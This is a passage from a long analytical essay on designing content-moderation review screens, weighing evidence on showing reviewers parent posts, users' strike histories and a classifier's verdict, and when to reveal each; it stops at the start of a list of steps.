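The answers are also self-reports, and people may describe what they think a good moderator does rather than what they do themselves. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan found candidates through forums about moderating and sent invitations to 1,400 communities, so the 110 who finished the survey are probably keener than most moderators. One of them wrote that his queue usually holds fewer than 150 items and takes him under ten minutes to clear. At 150 items, that's about four seconds each, which doesn't leave time to read many threads.

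Reading the thread does not always affect the decision. One moderator said she reads the full discussion when she finds a rule violation, but it "won't change the need to remove the comment". She reads on because other people in the same argument have often broken the same rule. The survey shows that moderators want to see the conversation, but it does not show how often seeing it changes their minds.

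### How often does the parent change the verdict?

Several research teams have collected judgements of the same comments with and without their context. The share of judgements that changed ranged from about 5% to about 38% across the studies.

*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) used 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group of crowd workers saw each comment alone, and another saw it with the parent comment and the discussion title. Each group gave three judgements per comment. The groups reached different verdicts on 13 comments (5.2%). The group that saw the context judged nine of these toxic and the other four not toxic.

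Xenos and colleagues made a similar comparison using 10,000 random news comments, setting new judgements by raters who saw the parent comment against existing judgements by raters who didn't. The yes-or-no verdict changed for 5.3% of comments, but smaller shifts were more common. When raters could see the parent, the share who found a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%.

Menini and colleagues used 8,018 tweets that each had at least one earlier tweet above them in the conversation. Three people judged each tweet after seeing the whole conversation up to that point. About three months later, the researchers collected three more judgements of each tweet from the same pool of workers, this time without the context. The share of tweets judged abusive was 18% without context and 10% with it.

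Yu and colleagues found the largest effect. They searched Reddit for comments containing hate words and built 6,846 pairs of a parent comment and its reply, with the hate word in one or the other. Separate groups of annotators, one shown the parent and one not, sorted the replies into hate, counter speech (which challenges hate) and neutral. According to the abstract, judgements changed for "most comments", but the paper's table and label shares imply about 38%.

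The gap comes mainly from how the researchers chose the comments. Most random comments are harmless with or without the parent comment. In the Wikipedia experiment, 239 of the 250 looked harmless alone, so context could clear at most 11. Yu and colleagues searched for comments containing hate words. They also used three labels instead of two, so judgements could change in more ways.

A reviewer sees comments that already look bad, not a random sample, so the more useful figure is the share of them that turn out to be harmless. The last column of this table gives that share, calculated from the published counts and percentages.

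| Experiment | Comments | Context shown | Verdicts that changed | Looked bad alone but not with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 random Wikipedia comments | Parent and title | 5.2% | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 random news comments | Parent | 5.3% | Not given |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets with earlier tweets above them | All earlier tweets | At least 8.4% | At least 46% |
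| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit replies, with a hate word in the reply or its parent | Parent | About 38% | About 36% |

In all three experiments that allow the calculation, more than a third of the comments that looked bad on their own were fine in context. This was true even in the Wikipedia experiment, where the 5% figure could easily make parent comments seem unimportant.

Some of these verdicts would have changed without any added context. If one group picks out the worst-looking comments and a second group judges them again, the second group will usually be milder, even when it sees the same text. That could account for part of the 36% in either experiment, and 4 out of 11 is a tiny sample. It can't account for much of Menini and colleagues' result, because chance disagreement would have left the total number of abusive tweets about the same, and the total fell from 1,472 to 800.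 But their sample may be skewed, because under 40% of the tweets that earlier researchers had labelled abusive were still available, compared with 55% of the others. If the worst ones had disappeared, context would overturn a larger share of abuse verdicts in this sample than in a live queue.

The experiments also suggest that a classifier that processes comments one at a time will tend to miss toxic comments that look harmless alone. These won't reach a human reviewer unless another user reports them. Of the 16 Wikipedia comments that people judged toxic in context, nine had looked harmless alone. In Yu and colleagues' data, so had roughly 43% of the comments judged hateful in context, if counter speech counts as harmless. (They read the table behind this figure in the opposite direction, but the percentages only add up this way.)

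### Could the classifier read the parent instead?

Most classifiers still assess a post without the parent post or thread. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) describes this as the norm, despite a few recent exceptions. Language models can easily process the parent post too, but there is some evidence that they interpret replies poorly.

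Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments the raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar form of address and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku classified "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven models that Yue tested had this bias to some degree.

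People say "you" mostly when answering someone. In Yue's data, 23% of the non-toxic comments that start a thread contain a word like "you", compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. A model biased toward flagging such words will send reviewers many harmless replies from deep inside conversations, and these posts make the least sense on their own.

Showing Haiku the parent comment made its false flags rise even more steeply with depth in the thread. Some of the extra flags might be right, because the raters who supplied the reference labels had seen each comment alone. Yue also asked a general question about toxicity, and a model with a detailed policy on threats could behave differently. Still, a platform shouldn't assume that a flag on a reply takes proper account of the parent just because the model received it.

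### What reading more costs

The most obvious drawback of showing reviewers more of the conversation is the extra reading time. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) assumes in its simulation that a moderator reviews 100 short tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds. Parent posts in Xenos and colleagues' data were about 69 words long, which takes around 17 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If the reviewer read one for every flag, they would get through about 68 flagged posts an hour instead of 100.

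Reading whole threads takes much longer. Threads in one Reddit collection that Yue used average 19 comments. At 60 words per comment, a thread takes nearly five minutes to read, and a reviewer who read the whole thread every time would finish about 11 posts an hour.

It is hard to establish how much of this time paid reviewers have. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, writes that platforms' contract moderators typically review hundreds of items a day and have seconds for each decision. Silver denied that Facebook's reviewers had quotas and said the company encouraged them to take the time they needed, though it also had guidelines for how long each type of content should take. If a platform measures speed, its reviewers will probably try to avoid extra clicks, so the parent should be on the screen without one.

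Reviewers may also pay less attention when they have more text to read. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave workers all the earlier comments, the workers tended to ignore the context completely. The researchers then showed only the parent comment and title, and asked whether the parent was more or less toxic than the comment being rated. Yu and colleagues showed annotators the parent first and the reply after a short delay. They left out the rest of the thread because earlier research suggested that a full conversation can affect an annotator's own stance. For a threat, a platform could ask the reviewer "What is this replying to?", which is difficult to answer without reading the parent.

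Showing more of the conversation also exposes the reviewer to more abuse, because the thread she has to read to judge one hateful comment may contain ten more. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested tools that hide the target of a hateful comment or paraphrase its offensive parts. It found no significant difference in moderators' accuracy, although the groups who worked with paraphrases or could reveal the original took longer. This doesn't prove that softened text is just as good, and hiding the target would remove information a reviewer badly needs when judging a reply. A reasonable compromise is to show the flagged post and its parent in full and soften the rest of the thread until she chooses to reveal it.

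The other people in the thread have a privacy interest too. They may have written about their health or marriage in a closed group and done nothing to warrant a stranger reading it. Yu and colleagues replaced usernames with "User_A" and "User_B", and a case view could do the same. Each person must keep the same label throughout the thread so that the reviewer can see when the target replies. In a closed group, the platform should also record when someone opens the full conversation and why.

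### One parent or the whole thread?

For any flagged reply, the parent should appear automatically, together with the target's next answer if there is one. That is cheap, and it covers most of what the experiments tested. The rest of the thread should open when one of these applies:

- The parent is itself a fragment, such as "no, you", or answers something the reviewer can't see.
- Several people are talking and it isn't clear who "you" is.
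- The flag is for a threat, bullying or a slur, and the parent leaves both a harmless and a harmful reading open.
- The target has objected, or the same user has replied to the target several times.
- The parent is missing, or someone has edited it.

There is some evidence that longer context helps. In Menini and colleagues' data, 12% of tweets with one earlier tweet were judged abusive in context, compared with 6% of those with more than five. But tweets in the longer conversations were also judged abusive less often without any context (14%, compared with 20% in the shortest). Context therefore cut the abusive share by 42% in the shortest conversations and 56% in the longest, a much smaller difference than the paper's comparison suggests. The researchers also never showed the same tweet with one earlier tweet and then with six, which would be the proper test of how many earlier tweets a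 reviewer needs.

Software could help decide when to show more. Xenos and colleagues trained a language model to predict, from a comment alone, how much the parent comment would change people's judgements. They then collected new ratings for the 250 comments it ranked highest and for 250 random ones. By a looser measure than a changed verdict, 39.6% of the model's picks depended on context, against 17.2% of the random comments. They suggest using such a model to tell moderators when to read the parent. For threats that would be a mistake, because if the model missed a case, the reviewer might not see the one post that explains the reply. The model would be more useful for deciding when to open the wider thread, with the parent always shown.

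In the match version, none of the five conditions applies. If the other user's next reply is "nine sharp, loser", the reviewer can leave the post up after about twenty seconds of extra reading. In the break-up version, the parent message doesn't make clear whether the writer is a former partner or a friend, so the reviewer sees the thread. In an earlier comment, the same user might have asked for her new address or offered to carry boxes.

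### Deleted posts, edits and live video

If the woman in the break-up version gets frightened and deletes her post, the reviewer can no longer see the reply's parent. The platform should save a copy of the parent when it flags the reply, and delete that copy once the appeal period ends. The case view should show the copy along with who removed the original and when, because a post its author deleted two minutes after a threat means something different from one moderators took down last week. If no copy exists, the case view should show that too, so the reviewer doesn't mistake the reply for a standalone post. Without the parent, she is back at 47%, which on the earlier costs still favours removing the reply but not closing the account.

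Edits are more dangerous because a changed parent post looks complete. The other user could write "Rematch at nine", wait for the reply, then change the post to "I've left him" and report the reply as a threat. The case view should show the parent post as it was when the reply appeared, next to any later versions and the time of each change. It should also show the flagged reply's edit history, since its author may have rewritten it after the classifier scored it.

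A comment on a live video may be a reply to something said aloud rather than to a written post. For example, a viewer might type "you're dead tonight" in response to something the streamer said ten seconds earlier. The platform should save the video from about a minute before the comment, along with the chat. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan cite earlier research which found that moderators of Discord's voice channels struggled to collect evidence because there were few records of what people had said.

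Listening to a speech clip doesn't always make clear whether it is toxic. The annotators in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) at first agreed unanimously on only 66% of clips, and couldn't tell whether one speaker who swore at people was joking. After long discussion, they reached a consensus on all but one clip. A reviewer watching a live stream doesn't have time for that, so she may have to hide the comment first and then replay the minute that led up to it.

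## Should the reviewer see the user's history?

The reviewer in the invented case can now read the conversation, but all she knows about the account's past is that it has two strikes. Suppose the platform lets her open the record of those strikes. She finds that the platform reversed one of them on appeal, after deciding that the removed post broke no rule.

She could use a record like this in three ways:

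- To interpret an ambiguous post. Have these two users joked like this before?
- To decide whether the post broke a rule. Does a past violation make another one more likely?
- To choose the penalty. Has this user already had a warning?

Some volunteer moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey opened a user's history to see whether a reported comment was a single lapse, which might deserve a warning, or part of a pattern of trolling, which might lead to a permanent ban. One moderator also used the history to interpret borderline comments that could be sarcasm, and looked for trolling in other communities too. Another checked only the user's history in the moderator's own community and said they "do not punish a person for behavior outside of the sub".

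Reviewers should generally judge the post first and look up the user's record only when choosing the penalty, though this policy needs some exceptions. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows moderators the same posts with and without the author's past violations, so the evidence has to come from related studies.

### Interpreting an ambiguous post

Facts about an author can change how people read a post. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked crowd workers whether 1,351 tweets were offensive. Separate groups of workers gave five ratings per tweet under each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a hint about the author's race. The third was asked to consider the author's likely race directly.

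In 42.5% of the first group's ratings of tweets in African American English, workers said that the tweet could offend someone. The share was 33.1% with the dialect notice and 30.1% with the race notice. The race notice also cut the share of ratings in which workers were offended themselves, from 26.9% to 18.0%. The dialect notice had no significant effect on that share.

Software had estimated the dialect from the words of each tweet, so the notices changed how people read the tweets without telling them anything about the author's past behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that the milder ratings were correct. Three-quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But speakers of the dialect use many of these words without meaning offence, so the ratings probably moved in the right direction. A platform could get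 much of this benefit from a note about the dialect, without showing reviewers a guess at anyone's race.

The two users' earlier conversation would be the most helpful history for judging the invented reply. *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (Bickert, 2023) gives the example of someone who jokes "I'm on my way to kidnap you" before taking a friend out to dinner. If two users had joked like that for years without a complaint, a reviewer would have good reason to read the next such message as a joke. A strike record can't show this because it lists only the posts the platform punished.

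Earlier posts can also show that a harmless-looking one is harmful. A man who writes "nice coat" to a stranger once is probably being friendly. If he writes it every morning after she has asked him to stop, he is harassing her, even though no single message would look like a violation.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes a case in which looking up earlier posts about the same target would have helped Meta. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers published two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and a third post calling her a "whore". She complained through Meta employees she knew, and Meta removed only the insult. After a second complaint, it found the bullseye posts and closed the account, along with others linked to the same user, two of which had also targeted her.

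The bullseye images were threats by themselves, so Meta's main failure was not reviewing them promptly. Still, a search for the user's other posts about the journalist could have found them when she first complained. When users report an account, Meta checks its name, profile picture, strikes and "a limited number" of recent posts. On a busy account, those posts could easily all be newer than a threat made two months ago.

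### Deciding whether the post broke a rule

A user's record can be legitimate evidence of intent. If Meta has already warned someone for publishing an ex-partner's address, it's harder to believe they did it innocently the second time. Some rules cover only repeated conduct, such as continuing to message a person who has asked to be left alone. A reviewer can't apply a rule like that without seeing the earlier messages.

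A user's history can mislead a reviewer if she reasons that this user breaks rules, so this post probably breaks one too. Rule 404(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a similar argument in United States federal trials. A prosecutor can't use past wrongdoing to argue that the defendant has a bad character and therefore probably committed this crime, but can use it for other purposes, such as showing intent, knowledge or a plan. If the jury convicts, the judge can consider earlier convictions when choosing the sentence.

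This is close to the policy of showing reviewers a user's record only when they choose a penalty. Past conduct often has some value as evidence, but jurors may give it too much weight or punish someone for being a bad person. A reviewer who decides in a few seconds could make the same mistakes.

The comparison fails in several ways, though, some of which favour hiding the record and others showing it. A strike is weaker evidence than a conviction, because a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a strike may come from software whose decision no person checked. But a jury may hear witnesses for days, while the reviewer has three words and perhaps a short thread, so weak evidence can be more useful to her. She also doesn't need to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. Under the earlier assumptions about the harm from each kind of error, she should remove a possible threat at a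 probability of 20%, and the platform can restore the reply if she is wrong. Hiding the record from her also doesn't keep it out of the decision if the classifier has already used it.

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) provides some evidence on how moderators treat people whose status makes them look suspicious. It covers volunteer moderators on 23 language editions of Wikipedia, who can see whether an editor has an account and whether a registered editor has created a profile (a "user page"). They can also turn on a tool that puts a coloured flag beside an edit when a classifier's damage score passes a threshold.

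The researchers compared edits whose scores fell just above and just below each threshold. These edits should be nearly equal in quality, so the flag probably caused any jump in how often moderators undid them. The table gives the model's estimates for English Wikipedia.

| Flag | Editor | Undone without the flag | Undone with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
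| "Maybe damaging" | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| "Likely damaging" | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| "Likely damaging" | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Registered, with a user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Registered, without a user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |

Without a flag, moderators undid edits by unregistered users two or three times as often as edits by registered users with similar scores. Flags narrowed the gap from 8.9 percentage points to 4.9 at the lower threshold, and from 18 to 5.7 at the higher one. Moderators may have relied less on who had made an edit once they had a signal about the edit itself. But flags widened the gap between editors with and without user pages from 1.6 points to 10.7, so they seem to have drawn more suspicion onto people who already looked like newcomers.

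The design can isolate the effect of a flag but not the effect of lacking an account, because unregistered users' edits might have been worse in ways the score missed. However, the researchers also found that the classifier was biased against unregistered users, which suggests their edits were, if anything, less damaging than others with the same score. That makes undue suspicion a more likely explanation for at least part of the gap.

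The extra removals don't seem to have been especially careless. When moderators undid an unregistered user's edit, a third person restored it 2.81% of the time if it had been flagged "likely damaging", compared with 3.08% if it hadn't. This is a weak check, because few people go back to defend a stranger's edit.

Two strikes are a much stronger cue than a missing user page, so they could easily sway a reviewer more. She should decide what the post means from the post, the thread and the earlier contact between the two users, unless the rule concerns repeated conduct or the past violation bears on intent. The platform could withhold the strike record until she has decided.

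### Choosing the penalty

The case for showing a user's history is strongest when the reviewer is deciding on a penalty. Platforms punish users partly to change what they do next, so it matters whether someone has already ignored a warning.

Strike systems turn this idea into a schedule of penalties. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) summarises those of YouTube and Facebook, and the Oversight Board's decision adds detail on Meta's. Communities can have their own schedules. According to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit debating community, banned users after three removals within six months.

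| Where | Early violations | How long a violation counts | Repeated violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | A warning, then temporary limits on posting | 90 days | Removal of the channel at three strikes |
| Facebook | Usually a warning, then limits on particular features | One year | Increasingly long blocks on posting, then closure at a set threshold |
| Instagram | Usually a warning | One year | Increasingly long blocks on live video, then closure at a set threshold |
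| r/changemyview | Removal of the comment | Six months | A ban at three removals |

The severity of strikes matters as well as their number. Meta counts severe strikes towards a separate threshold for closing an account, and it can skip the strike system for the worst violations. It usually gives no strike for removing a post that was already more than 90 days old, or more than four years old for severe violations. Users may struggle to follow these rules. The Oversight Board found that one Meta page put a 30-day block on posting at five strikes and another put it at ten.

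The same "2 strikes" could mean that an account is one step from removal or that its owner has barely been warned. The count also doesn't show what the platform has already tried. Meta had restricted the journalist's harasser ten times, seven of them for 30 days. The Board called this record "relevant, albeit not dispositive" and took it as a sign that he didn't respond to sanctions. But all ten restrictions only stopped him from broadcasting live, and the Board doubted that this was much of a penalty for someone whose violations were ordinary posts. The number of restrictions therefore probably overstates how hard Meta had tried.

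Meta's data support giving people several chances. Bickert wrote in 2023 that nearly 80% of users with "a low number of strikes" did not break the company's rules again within 60 days. Meta therefore delayed most Facebook account restrictions until the seventh violation, while acting earlier and more harshly on serious violations. The Oversight Board (2023), which had long complained that penalties could be disproportionate and opaque, welcomed the change.

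The figure is less useful for judging a post. It implies that slightly more than one in five of these users broke the rules again. Meta didn't give the rate for users without strikes, but if it were one in 100, a short record would make a violation about 20 times as likely. Even so, a user who reoffends once in 60 days might publish hundreds of harmless posts in that time, and the figure covers every kind of violation, so it is very weak evidence of whether one particular reply is a threat. It also leaves out violations Meta missed and counts anything Meta removed by mistake.

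Other studies suggest that early penalties can work, though they disagree about how severe the penalties need to be. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) compared users whose comments scored just above and just below a threshold for automatic deletion. First-time offenders also received a warning. Those just below the threshold averaged 0.23 further interventions over the next week, and deletion reduced this by 0.12, or about half. Part of the improvement came from users commenting less, as deletion also reduced the number of comments they wrote from about 13 to 8.4. Interventions per comment fell by roughly a quarter.

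Roblox, a gaming platform, tested longer suspensions in two field experiments with 511,304 and 262,745 users. According to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*, users with a first violation for harassment, bullying or scamming were suspended for either an hour or a day, and users with a second for either one day or three. In both experiments, the longer suspension led to less reoffending and fewer reports from other users. Gleason, Leavitt and Daly (2025) also found in *In Suspense About Suspensions?* that longer suspensions were more effective for first-time violators.

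The Roblox result weakens the case for starting with the mildest step, though the experiments compared suspensions with each other and not with a warning that explains the rule. An earlier study, *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019), found no significant difference in reoffending between blocks of up to a day and longer ones. More users quit within a month after a long block (30%) than after a shorter one (24%). But the study was observational, and the worst offenders may have received the longest blocks, which would hide any benefit. The Roblox result is stronger evidence that length matters, at least on a gaming platform. However, a longer first suspension also does more harm when the user didn't break the rule.

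### Why a strike count can mislead

Meta gave its own mistakes as one reason for softening its penalties. Since then, it has let users erase a first strike, unless it was for a severe violation, by completing a short lesson about the rule. According to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025), over 2.1 million Facebook users and 290,000 Instagram users did so in three months. Most people who started the lesson also answered a survey, and the results suggest how many think their strike was wrong. Over 35% of the Facebook respondents, upwards of 700,000 people, chose "You misunderstood my post."

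Users have a motive to blame the platform, so this isn't an error rate. But the lesson makes records harder to interpret, because Meta's notice lets users either appeal or take the lesson to remove the warning. Someone with a wrong strike may well take the lesson because it's quicker, and then nobody records Meta's mistake. Someone who did break the rule can also end up with a clean record. Meta didn't report how many people broke the rules again after finishing the lesson.

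Strikes also depend on who sees a user's posts and reports them. Imagine two users who each write 1,000 posts a year, ten of which break a rule. One argues about politics with people who report five of the ten, and the other talks to friends who report one. Even if reviewers judge every report correctly, the first user gets five strikes and the second gets one for the same conduct. In practice the gap could be wider, because users sometimes coordinate reports against people they disagree with.

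Biased classifiers add to the problem. Sap and colleagues trained one on a widely used set of labelled tweets, and it marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The classifier is old and very simple by current standards. But if a platform issued strikes based on results like these, speakers of the dialect would collect wrong strikes about five times as fast for equally harmless posts. A reviewer would then see a long record and mistake it for evidence about the person. If the next classifier used that record as an input, it would flag these speakers even more.

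### What the history panel should show

A useful panel would replace the bare count with a short list of recent and relevant violations. For a flagged threat, that means earlier threats, bullying and harassment. A strike for using someone else's music can stay out of sight, although the software will still count it when working out the penalty. The panel should include:

- Each relevant strike that still counts, with its date, the rule, the removed post and the penalty that followed.
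- Whether software or a person made the decision, and whether anyone has reviewed it since.
- Reversed decisions, in a separate list and outside the total.
- Strikes that the user cleared by taking a lesson, with a label to that effect.
- Earlier posts to or about the same person, including harmless ones and those from linked accounts.
- The number of posts the account published over the same period.

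The last item gives the reviewer a sense of scale. Two violations in 40 posts suggest a very different user from two in 20,000.

A record of reversed decisions can help the user. If three reviewers have already mistaken the same sort of joke for a threat, the fourth should know about those mistakes. The argument for deleting reversed decisions completely is that a reviewer may suspect that someone with many accusations must have done something. The platform should remove reversed strikes from the data that the classifier uses.

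Keeping the removed post matters because a record that says only "bullying, March" could refer to a cruel campaign or a rude word. Keeping the post also lets someone check the strike later. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* infers from r/changemyview's rules that its moderators could still read removed comments after 30 days, since they couldn't otherwise consider appeals against bans.

The panel should show one entry per violation. A Reddit moderator told Bajpai and Chandrasekharan that the site's log can hold up to three entries for the same content, which makes it "a royal pain" to find out whether someone is a repeat offender. A hurried reviewer could mistake one removal for three. The Oversight Board wants users to be able to see their past violations and pending appeals too, which would let them challenge a wrong strike before it counts against them again.

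### What the reversed strike changes

Suppose that the two strikes, which together tripled the odds of a real threat, contributed equally, so each multiplied the odds by about 1.73 (the square root of 3). Taking out the reversed strike lowers the odds from 900 to 999 to about 520 to 999, or from 47% to 34%. If the remaining strike were for something irrelevant, such as copyright, it would make sense to take that out too, which gives 23%. The two possible parent posts then change these figures by the same ratios as before:

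| What the reviewer can see | Both strikes counted | One strike counted | No strikes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | 47% | 34% | 23% |
| The reply under the post about a match | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| The reply under the post about a break-up | 82% | 72% | 60% |

No row crosses the 20% threshold for removing the reply, so the strikes don't change that decision. This result depends on the invented numbers, and 23% is close enough to 20% that a user's record could change the decision in a slightly different case. But the parent post matters far more than the strikes.

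Removing the reply adds a second strike instead of a third, so the account stays open, but only if the platform deleted the old strike after the appeal. If it restored the post but left the strike, the software will close a seven-year-old account partly because of a post that broke no rule, and a reviewer who sees only "2 strikes" can't catch the mistake.

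## In what order should the reviewer see the evidence and the classifier's verdict?

The invented case view now holds the reply, the parent post, the strike record, and a score of 0.91 with a note on what the classifier used. Suppose the platform adds the classifier's reason for the flag: "Names a target and a time." If everything appears at once, the reviewer will probably look at the score and the reason first, because they are quick to read and already give the classifier's verdict.

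When an account is at stake, or when the reviewer is unsure, she should read the reply and its parent, record a provisional finding, and only then see the classifier's score. The evidence for this order comes mostly from studies of people doing other kinds of work, and it is weaker for routine posts with small penalties.

### Trusting a flag too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough checking. A reviewer who sees "threat, 0.91" before the post may think "Rematch at nine" means a second fight, even though she would have thought of a game without the score. If she accepted every flag in the hypothetical threat queue, she would remove 999 harmless posts along with the 900 threats.

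She can also dismiss a correct flag because earlier ones were wrong. In the version of the queue where only 8% of flags are right, there is a 43% chance that any ten flags in a row are all wrong. After a run like that, she may clear the eleventh without reading it properly, and it could be a real threat.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people seldom examine each piece of advice from an AI. They form a general view of how good the AI is, then follow or ignore its advice accordingly. If so, accepting the classifier's wrong verdicts and rejecting its correct ones come from the same habit, and telling reviewers to trust the classifier less would mostly replace the first error with the second.

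### Four ways to show the verdict

- **Verdict first.** The reviewer sees "threat, 0.91", reads the reply and its parent, and decides. This is quick, but she reads everything with the score in mind.
- **Item first.** She reads the reply and its parent, records a provisional finding, sees the verdict, and keeps or changes her finding.
- **No verdict.** She decides without ever seeing the score. She can still guess that something flagged the post because it is in her queue, unless staff mix in unflagged posts. She also loses anything useful that only the classifier had, such as a pattern of logins.
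- **Verdict with reasons.** She sees the score with highlighted words, a written explanation, or arguments for and against. The platform can show these before or after she makes her own finding.

Buçinca and colleagues' experiment is the closest test of the item-first design. They showed 199 crowd workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In some versions, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In others, they first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 64% of the time in the immediate versions and 48% in the others.

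*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of presenting an AI's reasons. The 450 participants, ordinary users in Germany, reported illegal posts on a mock social network and chose which criminal law each post broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a short reason. Another saw arguments for and against several laws, though when the AI was wrong, these arguments still leaned towards the wrong law. A third group had no AI help.

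In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 paid raters answered questions about factual claims, bias and the safety of AI agents' plans. Some saw a language model's three best answers in random order, each with a short argument for it.

| Experiment | What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
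| Buçinca and colleagues | No advice | About 40% | 49% |
| | Advice at once | About 72% | 8% |
| | Advice after a choice, a wait or a click | About 67% | 27% |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| Shi and colleagues | No help | About 76% | 36.7% |
| | Three possible answers | About 84% | 20.6% |

The figures marked "about" follow from the published averages. For the meals, the table counts only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

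Slowing people down helped them reject bad advice, but it seems to have made them reject some good advice too. Their overall accuracy was 57%, against 56% for people who saw the advice immediately. The three slower versions didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. People with no advice still did best on the questions that the AI got wrong.

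Arguments for and against look more promising. They raised accuracy by 28 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 4.7 when it was right, though the drop could be chance. On those figures, they produce more correct answers if the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven (4.7 / (4.7 + 28) = 14%). In the invented example, more than half of the threat classifier's flags are wrong. When the AI was right, the median decision took longer with the arguments (236 seconds) than with the single suggestion (204 seconds).

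However, the posts counted in this comparison were all illegal, so the result shows that people chose the right law more often, not that they were better at recognising harmless posts. The arguments also didn't make people more restrained. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, 91.7% of those who saw both sides still chose a severe action, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion, though the difference wasn't significant.

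Shi and colleagues' result suggests that listing alternatives isn't enough. In one set of questions, when the model's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one. Each answer came with a reason in its favour, so raters had little help ruling any out. On detailed unsafe plans, perhaps the closest task to reviewing a flagged post, accuracy was 89.7% without assistance and 81.2% with it. The comparison was observational, so differences between the raters may explain some of the gap.

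*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found that showing people the model's two candidate answers on 122 low-confidence questions raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong.

AI advice can still be worth having. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing court rulings against people who hadn't answered a lawsuit. The assistant was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement they checked. People who used it caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its wrong advice. Hiding the verdict of a classifier that accurate would probably do harm, but that conclusion doesn't extend to a classifier whose flags are wrong half the time.

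### Faster, but not more accurate

None of those experiments used professional moderators, but Calabrese, Neves and colleagues tested 25 Snapchat moderators, none of them new hires, in *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024). Each moderator judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with a general description of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with labelled highlights. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the highlights would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

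The highlights saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of an average of 18.14 seconds. The general descriptions saved no time, and in a later survey 92% of the moderators said they ignored them or looked at them only when in doubt. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy.

The researchers also planted errors in each set. 10% of the posts were harmless but came with an explanation of why they broke the rules, and another 10% broke the rules but came with the wrong explanation. The moderators were no less accurate on either group than when they saw the posts without explanations. This is the best evidence that experienced reviewers can avoid being misled by a bad flag, and it makes the results for crowd workers look less worrying.

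It is also an easier test than the invented threat queue. Nine in ten of the posts broke the rules, so a moderator who removed everything would have scored 90%. The explanations came from human annotators and the researchers' edits, and a language model might write more persuasive ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

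Experience may also reduce the benefit of good advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that raters improved with practice until AI assistance no longer helped them. Presenting an explanation in steps may not help either. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's help. An analysis written by a language model didn't significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the AI, whether they saw the analysis all at once or in steps.

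### Sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have a procedure for a similar problem. In a 2006 experiment, the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. They told the examiners it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Four of the five no longer called it a match. Five people is a tiny sample, but each of the four contradicted their own earlier judgement.

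Dror and colleagues later proposed "linear sequential unmasking", in which an examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. Facts that could bias the comparison, such as a confession, come later or not at all. The examiner can revise the first record within limits, but has to document any change.

A platform can't copy this exactly. A laboratory can leave a confession out of the comparison because it has no bearing on whether two prints match. But a reviewer needs the parent post before she makes any finding, because it can determine what a reply means. She should see the classifier's score later, because it is another opinion about words she can read for herself.

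### A sequence for the case view

A moderation version could have six steps:

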